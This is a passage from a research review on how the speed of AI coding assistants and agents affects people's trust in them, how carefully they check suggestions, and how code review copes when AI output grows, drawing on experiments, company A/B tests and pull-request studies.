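Most of the results fit the explanation, partly because it is flexible. For example, if quick-thinking tasks look easy, people should favour fast answers to them. But Efendić and colleagues point out that some things people do effortlessly, such as recognising images, are difficult for algorithms. A task that was easy for the students could therefore have looked hard for the AI, and the explanation would then predict the opposite. Testing it properly requires asking participants how difficult the task seems before showing them any answers.

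The medium may matter as much as the task. Results in both voice experiments leaned towards fast answers, and people in conversation usually reply in under a second. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which silences of more than four seconds signalled that communication had broken down. A developer who types a request to an agent doesn't expect such a quick reply, so a nine-second wait may seem normal to her.

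A long wait can also suggest a fault. One participant who waited 20 seconds in the chatbot experiment wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off". Suspicion of a fault may also explain why people thought less of the algorithm when it was slow. Perceived effort is a weaker explanation, because it did not affect how accurate people thought the algorithm was. In the football study where each person saw only fast or only slow predictions, the gap in ratings grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth. People may have come to see the repeated pauses as a defect, but the researchers did not test this.

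People may also take speed as a sign of confidence. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports an experiment by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which people watched humans or AI systems make decisions and judged how confident each one was. Participants attributed more confidence to those that answered quickly, even when this was unjustified. A very fast agent could therefore seem both less thorough and more certain, and a developer who took speed for certainty might check less.

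With real products, the length of the wait is sometimes a clue to the quality of the answer. A developer has good reason to be warier of a quicker answer if the speed comes from a lower effort setting, but not if it comes from faster hardware running the same model. A supplier could also add a wait to make a weak model look more capable. Felicia Tan, the chatbot experiment's lead researcher, raised this possibility with WSN as an ethical problem.

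### Models that display their thinking

Many products now show text about what the model is doing while users wait. Tan and colleagues left out such text to study the delay alone, and showed participants only a pulsing cursor. People who can read the model's reasoning have less need to guess what a pause means, so the delay could affect them less, or they could treat the text instead of the delay as a sign of effort.

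Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had people ask a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the answer, some participants saw a statement of the chatbot's aims, which stressed either emotional support or expertise. Participants described the version that stressed expertise as trustworthy and competent. Those who saw no statement thought the chatbot had made little effort. The statement was a promise to be helpful and didn't show how the model reached its answer, so participants couldn't use it to check the advice.

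*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that extensive reasoning influenced people about as much as brief reasoning. In one phase of the experiment, participants had relevant information that they had been told the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If people judged the AI by how much work it appeared to have done, the extensive version should have swayed them more. Perhaps any visible sign of work is enough. In the chatbot experiment, ratings of thoughtfulness also levelled off between 9 and 20 seconds.

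Both experiments varied what people read, so they can't show how the length of the wait affects someone watching a model reason. Testing that would require showing the same reasoning at different speeds. This gap is important for coding agents because a model that generates 1,000 tokens per second can display its reasoning far faster than anyone can follow it. The developer would then see that the agent had reasoned at length but be unable to tell whether the reasoning was any good.

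### Trust ratings and reliance

In the chatbot experiment, people judged slower answers to be more thoughtful but copied them no more often. In the football study, people rated fast predictions more highly and also bet on them. One difference is that bettors had to choose among predictions they couldn't check, with the response time printed beside each one, while chatbot users could read the answer and decide whether it suited their purpose.

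Lavnikevich likewise found signs that response time mattered more when it was hard to tell whether an answer was correct. This and the stronger preference for speed among Americans who didn't know the football league suggest that an agent's speed will influence developers most in unfamiliar code, where they are also least likely to notice a mistake.

Even a measure of reliance doesn't show whether people rely on the right answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots in real conversations, notes that appropriate reliance depends on the accuracy of the advice. Lavnikevich's experiments show why this matters. Half of her answers were wrong, and participants knew it. If they believed a share *c* of the correct answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, the overall share they believed was

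*b* = (*c* + *w*) ÷ 2

Participants believed 64.7% of the answers in the text experiment and 68.2% in the voice experiment. Even if they believed every correct answer, they must also have believed at least 29% of the wrong ones in the text experiment and at least 36% in the voice experiment. If a faster system raised *b*, people might be accepting more correct answers, which would be an improvement, or more wrong ones, which would be over-reliance. To tell these apart, researchers have to report *c* and *w* separately at each speed.

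AI advice can make people more confident even when it is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them follow the AI less, though they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Participants showed the same reluctance to decline when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as many code suggestions do. The experiments did not vary the speed of the advice.

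Trust can also depend on whether people have checked the answers. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with a health chatbot that gave false information. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, 477 people took part, and those who used a friendly version, which typed out its replies gradually, trusted it more than those who got instant, impersonal replies. The versions differed in too many other ways to attribute this to speed. A button for verifying claims made almost no difference on its own. Half of the people who had a free choice used it, and trust fell considerably once people had checked. A developer who has stopped opening a fast agent's edits may likewise keep rating it highly because she no longer sees its mistakes.

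## Are faster code suggestions checked less?

Companies have measured response latency longest for the suggestions a code editor makes as a developer types. An inline completion appears as grey text at the cursor, and the developer accepts it by pressing Tab or dismisses it by continuing to type. A next-edit suggestion proposes a change to existing code, sometimes in another file, based on the developer's recent edits. These suggestions take from under a tenth of a second to about two seconds to appear. Several companies have tested faster versions on randomly chosen groups of developers. Developers generally accepted more code when suggestions appeared sooner, but the companies did not report whether they had read it.

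### Why late suggestions go to waste

An inline completion is valid only for the file as it was when the editor requested it. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in CodeCompose, an assistant that tens of thousands of developers use at Meta. If a developer presses another key or moves the cursor before a suggestion appears, it no longer applies and she never sees it. A developer typing four characters a second will therefore see a suggestion that takes two seconds only if she stops to think or decides to wait.

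Before Meta's engineers made it possible to cancel unneeded requests, 47% of the suggestions that the model generated never appeared on screen. When they introduced multi-line suggestions, which took a median of two seconds, each developer saw fewer suggestions per day. The number returned almost to its old level after they cut the median to 750 milliseconds and added a small spinner, which gave people a reason to pause by showing that a suggestion was coming.

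The number of suggestions that developers accept is a product of three things:

accepted suggestions = requests × share shown × share of shown suggestions accepted

Greater speed almost automatically raises the share of suggestions shown. It could raise or lower the last factor, the acceptance rate. A quick suggestion is more likely to match what the developer is still thinking about, but it can also appear when she doesn't want one. She might also accept it with less thought, and only this last effect would be a decline in review.

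Unlike an inline completion, an agent's edit stays in the file or in a list of changes until someone deals with it, even if it arrives late. A faster agent therefore can't get more edits accepted just by finishing before the next keystroke, so the editor results may not apply to agents.

### What happened to acceptance

Meta's tests are the most informative because the engineers sped up a model without replacing it. For a week, half the developers used the old version and half used the new one. A more efficient way of running part of the model cut median latency by 74%. Developers saw 13% more suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 8%. A second improvement cut the median generation time by 29%. Developers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more in total, but the acceptance rate fell by 1%. Dunay and colleagues think the faster system had started showing suggestions at unpromising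 moments, for example when a developer had just rejected one and typed a single character.

The second test offers slight evidence that developers judged the suggestions they saw. If they accepted the original suggestions as often as before, they accepted the additional ones only about two-thirds as often (17 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.65). Developers who accepted whatever appeared would have accepted both at the same rate. From these counts, the acceptance rate should have fallen by about 7%, but the reported fall was 1%. Meta's definition of the rate may explain the difference, because it excludes suggestions shown for less than 750 milliseconds.

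Other companies changed the model at the same time as the speed. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) describes ByteDance's test of next-edit suggestions, which compared a conventional model with one that revises several parts of the code at once. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, reported faster completions in *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) and again in *The road to better completions*. It has also published results for three releases of its next-edit suggestions. The table gives changes relative to the previous version, except where it shows both values.

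| Test | Latency | Acceptance rate | Other result | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunay and colleagues, first improvement | 74% lower | Up 8% | 13% more suggestions shown | Yes |
| Dunay and colleagues, second improvement | 29% lower | Down 1% | 26% more shown, 17% more accepted | Yes |
| Dunay and colleagues, later improvements, multi-line | 2,000 to 750 ms | Not given | 16% more characters accepted overall | No change reported |
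| *Diff Diffusion* | 116 to 70.8 ms | 23.8% to 24.0% | 9.6% more lines accepted per user | No |
| GitHub, completions, 2023 | 13% better | Up 6% | New filtering as well | No |
| GitHub, later completions | 35% lower | Up 12% | 20% more characters accepted and kept | No |
| GitHub, next edits, November release | Lower, no figure | Up 26.5% | 24.5% fewer suggestions shown | No |

The last row shows how the acceptance rate can rise even if developers don't accept more suggestions. Multiplying the two changes (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955) suggests that developers accepted 4% or 5% fewer next-edit suggestions than before. They also hid suggestions less often. The most likely explanation is that the new model made fewer unwelcome suggestions.

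ByteDance's result is also hard to attribute to speed. The new model was only 45 milliseconds faster, which is too little time to read a suggestion. In the company's offline tests, the best version of that model left the code alone in 96.4% of cases that needed no edit, compared with 91.7% for the old model. Developers may have accepted more lines because the suggestions were better, faster or both.

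*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,642 people in everyday use of a free editor extension that showed them pairs of code completions from ten models. The longer a pair took to arrive, the less likely people were to accept either completion. However, the study didn't assign delays at random. Slower models write different code, and longer completions take more time to generate, so the delay itself may not have put people off.

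Acceptance rates can also differ widely at the same latency. Google's *Smart Paste* (2025) describes a tool that adjusts pasted code to fit its new surroundings. Its median latency was 350 milliseconds in both a database query editor and a notebook environment, but people accepted 49% of its suggestions in the query editor and 35% in the notebook. Google's engineers suspect that the notebook's more complicated structure caused the difference.

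Some tools adjust latency based on how often developers accept suggestions. To avoid distracting the developer, the system in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) shortens the pause before a suggestion when she has accepted a large share of them in the past minute, and lengthens it when she has accepted few. Usage records from such a tool would show a correlation between short delays and high acceptance even if speed had no effect on developers.

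### Why acceptance does not measure review

ByteDance's developers rejected 76% of suggestions even when the model took only about 71 milliseconds, so they weren't accepting everything. But people reject most inline suggestions by continuing to type, which doesn't require reading them. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show how carefully developers checked the code they accepted.

An acceptance rate counts correct and faulty suggestions together, as does the share of chatbot answers that people believe. If a faster tool led a developer to accept more faulty suggestions and fewer correct ones, the rate might not change.

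Acceptance rates from different tools are also not comparable, because their definitions differ. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports a 22% acceptance rate at Meta for suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. That filter sensibly removes suggestions that nobody had time to notice. If it applies to accepted suggestions too, it also removes those accepted in under 750 milliseconds, which would be the least examined. *NES* (2025), which describes another next-edit tool, multiplies the raw rate by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion, raising it from about 24% to 43%.

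The time people take to choose a code suggestion may not show how carefully they checked it. In Copilot Arena, people took a median of seven seconds to choose between two completions, which Chi and colleagues regard as a sign that they considered both. Yet they picked the top one 86% of the time, although the software placed the two in random order. If quality alone had decided, they would have picked the top one about half the time. If some choices went to the top completion automatically and the rest split evenly, 72% of choices would have been automatic. People may have spent those seconds checking that the first completion was good enough without comparing it with the second, or looking at something else.

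Measuring how much accepted code remains helps identify suggestions that developers accept and soon delete. GitHub adopted such a measure after finding that pursuing a high acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions. However, developers don't necessarily review the code they keep. If a developer accepts 100 edits, ten of them faulty, and finds and removes eight of the faulty ones, 92 edits remain. If she finds and removes only two, 98 remain, so less careful review produces a higher retention score.

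Survey responses suggest that many people do little to check code suggestions. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about next-edit suggestions. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly verified security, and 32.0% said they only skimmed the output or rarely scrutinised it. Lyu and colleagues argue that a run of good suggestions lowers vigilance and makes pressing Tab a habit. That is plausible, and a faster tool would produce longer runs in the same time, but the survey did not compare fast tools with slow ones.

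### Checking after acceptance

Part of the difficulty is that developers often accept suggestions first and check them later. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers doing short coding tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled what they were doing at each point. Checking suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session, compared with 14.05% for writing new code and 4.2% for waiting for suggestions.

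The programmers labelled 61 moments as "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to return to it. Some did this because accepted code appears in colour, which is easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Others wanted to see where a series of one-line suggestions was going. When a suggested line calls a function that Copilot hasn't yet written, programmers can verify little until the function appears. Deferred suggestions did not differ significantly in length from the others.

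Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Both groups count as successes if success is measured by acceptances. Programmers checked 53.2% of the suggestions they accepted first immediately afterwards, and may have checked the rest later or not at all. When Mozannar and colleagues included time spent checking after acceptance, the average checking time for these suggestions rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds, so a timer that stopped at acceptance would have missed nearly four-fifths of it.

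If a faster tool led people to accept code suggestions sooner, it would look as though they were checking less, but they might only have moved the checking to after they accept. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow the code for at least several minutes after acceptance.

Faster suggestions could encourage developers to accept code first and check it later, because accepting a line is the quickest way to see the next one, which arrives almost at once. They could also discourage this if the tool becomes fast enough to offer a whole function that the developer can judge as a unit. With an agent on auto-approve, nearly all checking happens later, since the edits are already in the files when the developer looks. Codex-Spark doesn't run tests by default, which leaves even more to check at that point.

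The programmers spent so little time waiting that removing the wait would not have freed much time for review. If suggestions had appeared instantly and the programmers had spent all the saved time checking, checking would have risen from 22.4% to 26.6% of the session. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), waiting similarly took up about 4% of the time on tasks where developers could use AI. Speed could have a larger effect on review only by changing programmers' habits.

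Some developers report checking AI output more over time, and others report checking it less. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found a moderate shift towards verification among those who answered both surveys. However, one participant recalled using the tools more cautiously and checking more facts six months earlier. Another was spending more time assessing whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable. Changes in the tools, the tasks and the developers' experience could all have contributed.

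### The missing experiment

As with agents, no published experiment on simpler coding assistants appears to have varied speed alone and measured checking or missed defects. The nearest comparison is in *The RealHumanEval* (2024), where programmers worked with different models. Chat replies from CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds, twice as long as those from CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. The delay had no significant effect on the programmers' performance, but the models differed in more than speed, and task performance doesn't measure how much the programmers checked the code.

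One participant in that study said the replies were so slow that it was sometimes faster to write code from memory, even without being sure it would work. A slow assistant can therefore reduce developers' reliance on AI without making them more careful, because they replace the AI's unverified code with unverified code of their own.

Dunay and colleagues at Meta varied speed but did not measure review. Another Meta study, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), measured review with no variation in speed. For five weeks in late 2024, some code reviewers saw AI-written patches that responded to their comments, while a control group did not. Those who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code changes, and engineers' feedback suggested that they felt obliged to vet the AI's work before approving anything.

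Meta treated the extra time as a problem. Its engineers hid the patches from reviewers by default, and the increase disappeared. The people who wrote the original changes could still see the patches, so this may have been a reasonable division of labour. But a company that only tries to reduce review time could also mistake less checking for an improvement.

A company of that size could easily combine the two tests. It could give random groups of developers the same model at two speeds, then record how long they read each edit before and after accepting it, which tests they ran, and which faults they found. Researchers would have to plant some of the faults, because a developer who checks less also reports fewer of the naturally occurring ones.

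## What happens to review when code arrives faster than people can read it?

Latency is how long a developer waits for one result, and throughput is how many results arrive in a day. Her colleagues notice throughput because it determines how many changes they have to review.

How much a faster agent increases throughput depends on how much of its output the developer reads. In the invented example, suppose she spends 20 seconds writing each request. If she reads everything the agent writes, which takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds per request, she completes about 13 requests an hour with the 28-second turn and 14 with the 9.2-second turn. If she reads nothing, she completes about 75 with the slower turn and 123 with the faster one. The faster agent therefore produces much more code only if she skips the reading or leaves it to someone else.

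A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for the shared code, and a colleague normally reads and approves it before anyone merges it. Faster agents can increase the volume of code to review, but so can running several agents at once or using agents that can handle larger jobs. The field studies of pull requests did not record how quickly the agents responded, so they show how a large volume of code affects review but can't isolate the effect of agent speed.

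### How much review fits into a day

A reviewer's capacity is the time available divided by the time each change needs. Someone with 120 minutes a day who spends 10 minutes on each change can review 12. If 25 arrive, there are three ways to stay within the 120 minutes:

- She spends less time on each change, which leaves 4.8 minutes apiece.
- She keeps to 10 minutes and lets a queue form. It grows by 13 changes a day and reaches 65 after a working week.
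- She reviews 12 changes and the team merges the other 13, or 52%, unread.

Reviewing all 25 at the old pace would take 250 minutes, more than four hours. A team that can't find the extra hours must eventually read faster or read less, because its queue would otherwise keep growing every day.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared developers before and after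 they adopted AI, and allowed for company-wide changes, they put the gain at about 1.46 times.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, close to the increase from 12 changes to 25.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
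| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

All three responses in the capacity example appeared. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, if the percentages apply to the same months as the growth in volume. Review also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

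Pull requests also began to queue. Before the surge, nine in ten of those that drew written comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered sooner because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Changes also got longer, so the number of lines to review grew faster than the number of pull requests. If every change in the capacity example had the median length, the reviewer's load for the same 120 minutes would have risen from 420 lines to 1,525, or from 3.5 lines a minute to nearly 13.

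However, reviewers still checked AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those that the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. The extra time may reflect closer reading, but it also includes time when the pull request was waiting for someone to return to it, and the study did not measure reading time.

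The company's target may also have affected review, because engineers knew that management was counting merged pull requests and so had a reason to approve them quickly. A team without such a target might have let the queue grow for longer.

### Do flat revert rates show that quality held?

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at this company while human review declined. If weaker review had let through many obvious failures, that share should have risen. He et al. conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out damage that builds more slowly.

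Reverts are a weak test because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and a missing permission check can go unnoticed for months. A developer with a fast agent may also ask it for a fix instead of reverting. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

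The researchers looked for signs of new defects. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The check missed any fault that took longer than two weeks to surface or that a colleague repaired.

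Thinner review may also have done little harm, perhaps because the written comments had rarely caught serious defects or because the automated reviewers caught them instead. Telling whether either explanation is right, or whether people have yet to notice the faults, would require records of outages and security problems over a longer period.

### More code, fewer extra releases

At that company, the review rules loosened as the volume grew. Elsewhere, the stages done by people seem to have limited output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

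Developers who had adopted completions, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install). For interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next are poor substitutes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. If code and human effort had equal weight, a single stage would follow the formula

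output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% from the starting level. These figures weight the two inputs equally for illustration, but any weights produce a similar ceiling.

The gap between commits and releases is consistent with review being a bottleneck, but it doesn't measure review directly. A release can contain any number of changes, so a team could ship more in each one without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also had only indirect measures of software quality, such as ratings and downloads, so the unreleased code could be good software waiting for review or software that wasn't worth releasing.

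### How closely people review agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Of these, 61% received no review, and only AI reviewed 59% of the rest. By these counts, people reviewed about 16% of the total.

Many public projects also merge human-written changes without review. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other software, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. Fewer ordinary comments don't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because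 a reviewer who tells an agent to fix something may have read the code closely to find the fault.

Several other studies suggest that when reviewers do look at agents' code, they are at least as careful with it as with human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also found slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge for agents' pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, but they described much the same range of checks for them as for human-written ones.

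*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tended either to merge instantly or to go through repeated failed attempts. The average number of review rounds could therefore rise even while many changes merged with almost no review.

Teams may also be choosing sensibly which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, 41% of their refactorings (restructuring that should not change what the code does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. The authors take this as a sign that projects judge which agent changes are risky. Review of agents' changes had also become more common over time.

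Even a recorded approval may not mean that a person read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech start-up that required an approval for every pull request. The lead's account approved 88 of the engineers' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all 88 approvals. The engineers also used agents for their own approvals, though one engineer reported checking the agents' findings. That engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals and both merged without the fix. If other companies' engineers work this way, people review a smaller share of changes than the approval records show.

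### Less time per decision

None of these records shows what happens to a person's judgement when a 10-minute check has to be done in five. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested something similar with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants followed.

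In the larger experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, and half of them saw a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the time ran out, the timer turned red and counted into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation straight away, those with the timer took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 for those without it. They followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 41%. Accuracy scores hardly differed, at 0.74 with the timer and 0.77 without it.

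Although accuracy stayed nearly constant, the faster pace means many more accepted mistakes in the same amount of time. At those average speeds, a person without the timer would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and follow between two and three flawed recommendations. With the timer, she would finish about 29 and follow nearly seven. She would also solve many more puzzles correctly, so the trade-off is the same one the telephone clerks faced when their computers sped up.

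An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. The same people worked with and without the timer, and over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The timer also had less effect on speed, cutting the average from 48 seconds to 39. People who had worked with the timer stayed quick after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare, so the second experiment used separate groups. Code reviewers may likewise keep skimming after a backlog clears.

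Relying on the AI was partly a sensible response to time pressure. In the second experiment, accuracy without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under a timer, so the recommendations helped most when time was short.

The timer raised over-reliance less, from 36% to 44%, when participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which giving people less time to reconsider a first answer usually made them follow the AI less, presumably because they kept that answer. Code reviewers seldom write their own version before reading the agent's, so they are more like the participants who saw the recommendation first.

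The cut from 76 seconds to 41 is proportionally similar to the cut from 10 minutes to 4.8, so it's reasonable to expect hurried reviewers to accept more faulty code. The size of the effect could be quite different, though. Everything a person needed to solve the puzzles was on one screen, and the AI gave a reason that was easy to verify. A fault in code may depend on a file the reviewer hasn't opened, which would make haste more harmful. But developers have expertise that the participants lacked, and they can run the program.

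### Can tests and AI reviewers take over?

One reply is that people no longer need to read all the code. In an MIT Sloan article about the GitHub study, Demirer advises organisations to look at where people spend too much time and see how AI can help. For code review, that means automated tests and AI reviewers.

A test suite runs the same checks on the 25th change of the day as on the first, however fast changes arrive. But it catches only the faults its tests cover, and agents now write tests too. If an agent misunderstands a request, it can build the misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. This makes the 69% figure for unreviewed test changes less reassuring.

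AI reviewers are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The best AI reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs within its five most important comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

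People and AI together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. Adding the AI reviewer cuts the share of missed bugs from 50% to about 18%, and then removing the people raises it to about 28%. The even split between bugs that people caught and bugs they missed is partly a result of how Yang and colleagues built the test, though they found nearly the same split when they gathered the bugs. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

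The AI reviewers did worst on some of the changes that most need checking. Their odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the log length of a change, and agents tend to write longer changes. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Some also treated misleading descriptions or comments in the code as accurate. Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

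AI review also gives people more to read. The best AI reviewer wrote about 1,200 words per pull request. Reading that at 240 words a minute takes 5 minutes, slightly more than the 4.8-minute slot in the capacity example. Other models wrote a third as much but found fewer bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In another study they cite, covering 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

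AI reviewers can give only limited help to a developer who works in quick iterations, because they are slow. The best one tested took nearly 10 minutes per pull request, which is acceptable for a change that will wait hours for a colleague but far too slow for someone who gets a new edit every 9 seconds. The quickest took two to three minutes and found only about a third of the bugs.

The most promising use of these tools may be to decide where people should spend their time. In the capacity example, a reviewer could give 12 minutes each to the five riskiest changes and 3 minutes each to the other 20, and finish in 120 minutes. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much and how deeply people review, and deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review. But risky changes can be hard to recognise. A short change can look harmless and still break something in a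 distant file, and AI reviewers are also more likely to miss that kind of bug.

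## What do people do while an agent works?

A developer who watches an agent work may see that it has misunderstood her and stop it before it builds on the mistake. But a long turn gives her time to look elsewhere. The evidence on what people do in that time comes from interviews, one small experiment that logged where they went, and companies' accounts of their users.

### The middle range of waits

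Cognition argued in October 2025 that medium-length waits are the worst. A developer can stay focused if the agent answers within seconds and can do other work if it runs for hours, but a wait in between is too long to stay focused and too short to start something else. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) called this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death" in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, which announced a fast model for searching code. That step often took more than 60% of an agent's first turn.

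They also estimated that the chance of breaking a user's concentration "geometrically increases 10% every second". The wording is ambiguous. It could mean that a tenth of the people who are still focused lose focus each second, so that after *t* seconds

share still focused = 0.9^*t*

Or it could mean that the chance of having lost focus grows by a tenth each second from some starting value *p*:

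share still focused = 1 − *p* × 1.1^*t*

Cognition gives no starting value, so the table uses an assumed 5% for the second reading. The table includes the 9.2- and 28-second turns from the invented example.

| Wait | Still focused, first reading | Still focused, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 59% | 92% |
| 9.2 s | 38% | 88% |
| 20 s | 12% | 66% |
| 28 s | 5% | 28% |

The first reading fits poorly with Cognition's target of answering within five seconds, because two in five people would already have lost focus by then. On the second reading, the first few seconds do little harm, and everyone has lost focus after about 31 seconds. Pan and colleagues call the five-second target arbitrary and say that the threshold depends on how complex the request seems. They published no data, although they say that Cognition, which sells both quick and long-running agents, can observe how people use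 them.

Neither formula produces a valley, because in both a longer wait is always worse. Very long waits can be better than middling ones only if people can use the time for something else, and switching takes time. Suppose a developer needs 30 seconds to switch to another task and 30 seconds to switch back. A 28-second turn then leaves her no useful time, a 76-second turn leaves 16 seconds, and a half-hour run leaves 29 minutes. Real switching times will vary with the work, but a wait of about a minute could be awkward because switching could take up most of it.

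### Waits of about a minute

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the running record of the agent's steps unreadable, and watching it felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. The wait was hard to plan around because, as one put it, an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

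The researchers then observed 16 other people working with an agent. Half built small web tools and half made videos. Each person did one task with the normal interface and one with an extra panel designed by the researchers. With the normal interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs. The 35% leaves out time in other programs and glances at a phone, so people were probably inattentive for longer than it suggests. Participants were also thinking aloud while a researcher listened, which may have kept them at the task longer than usual.

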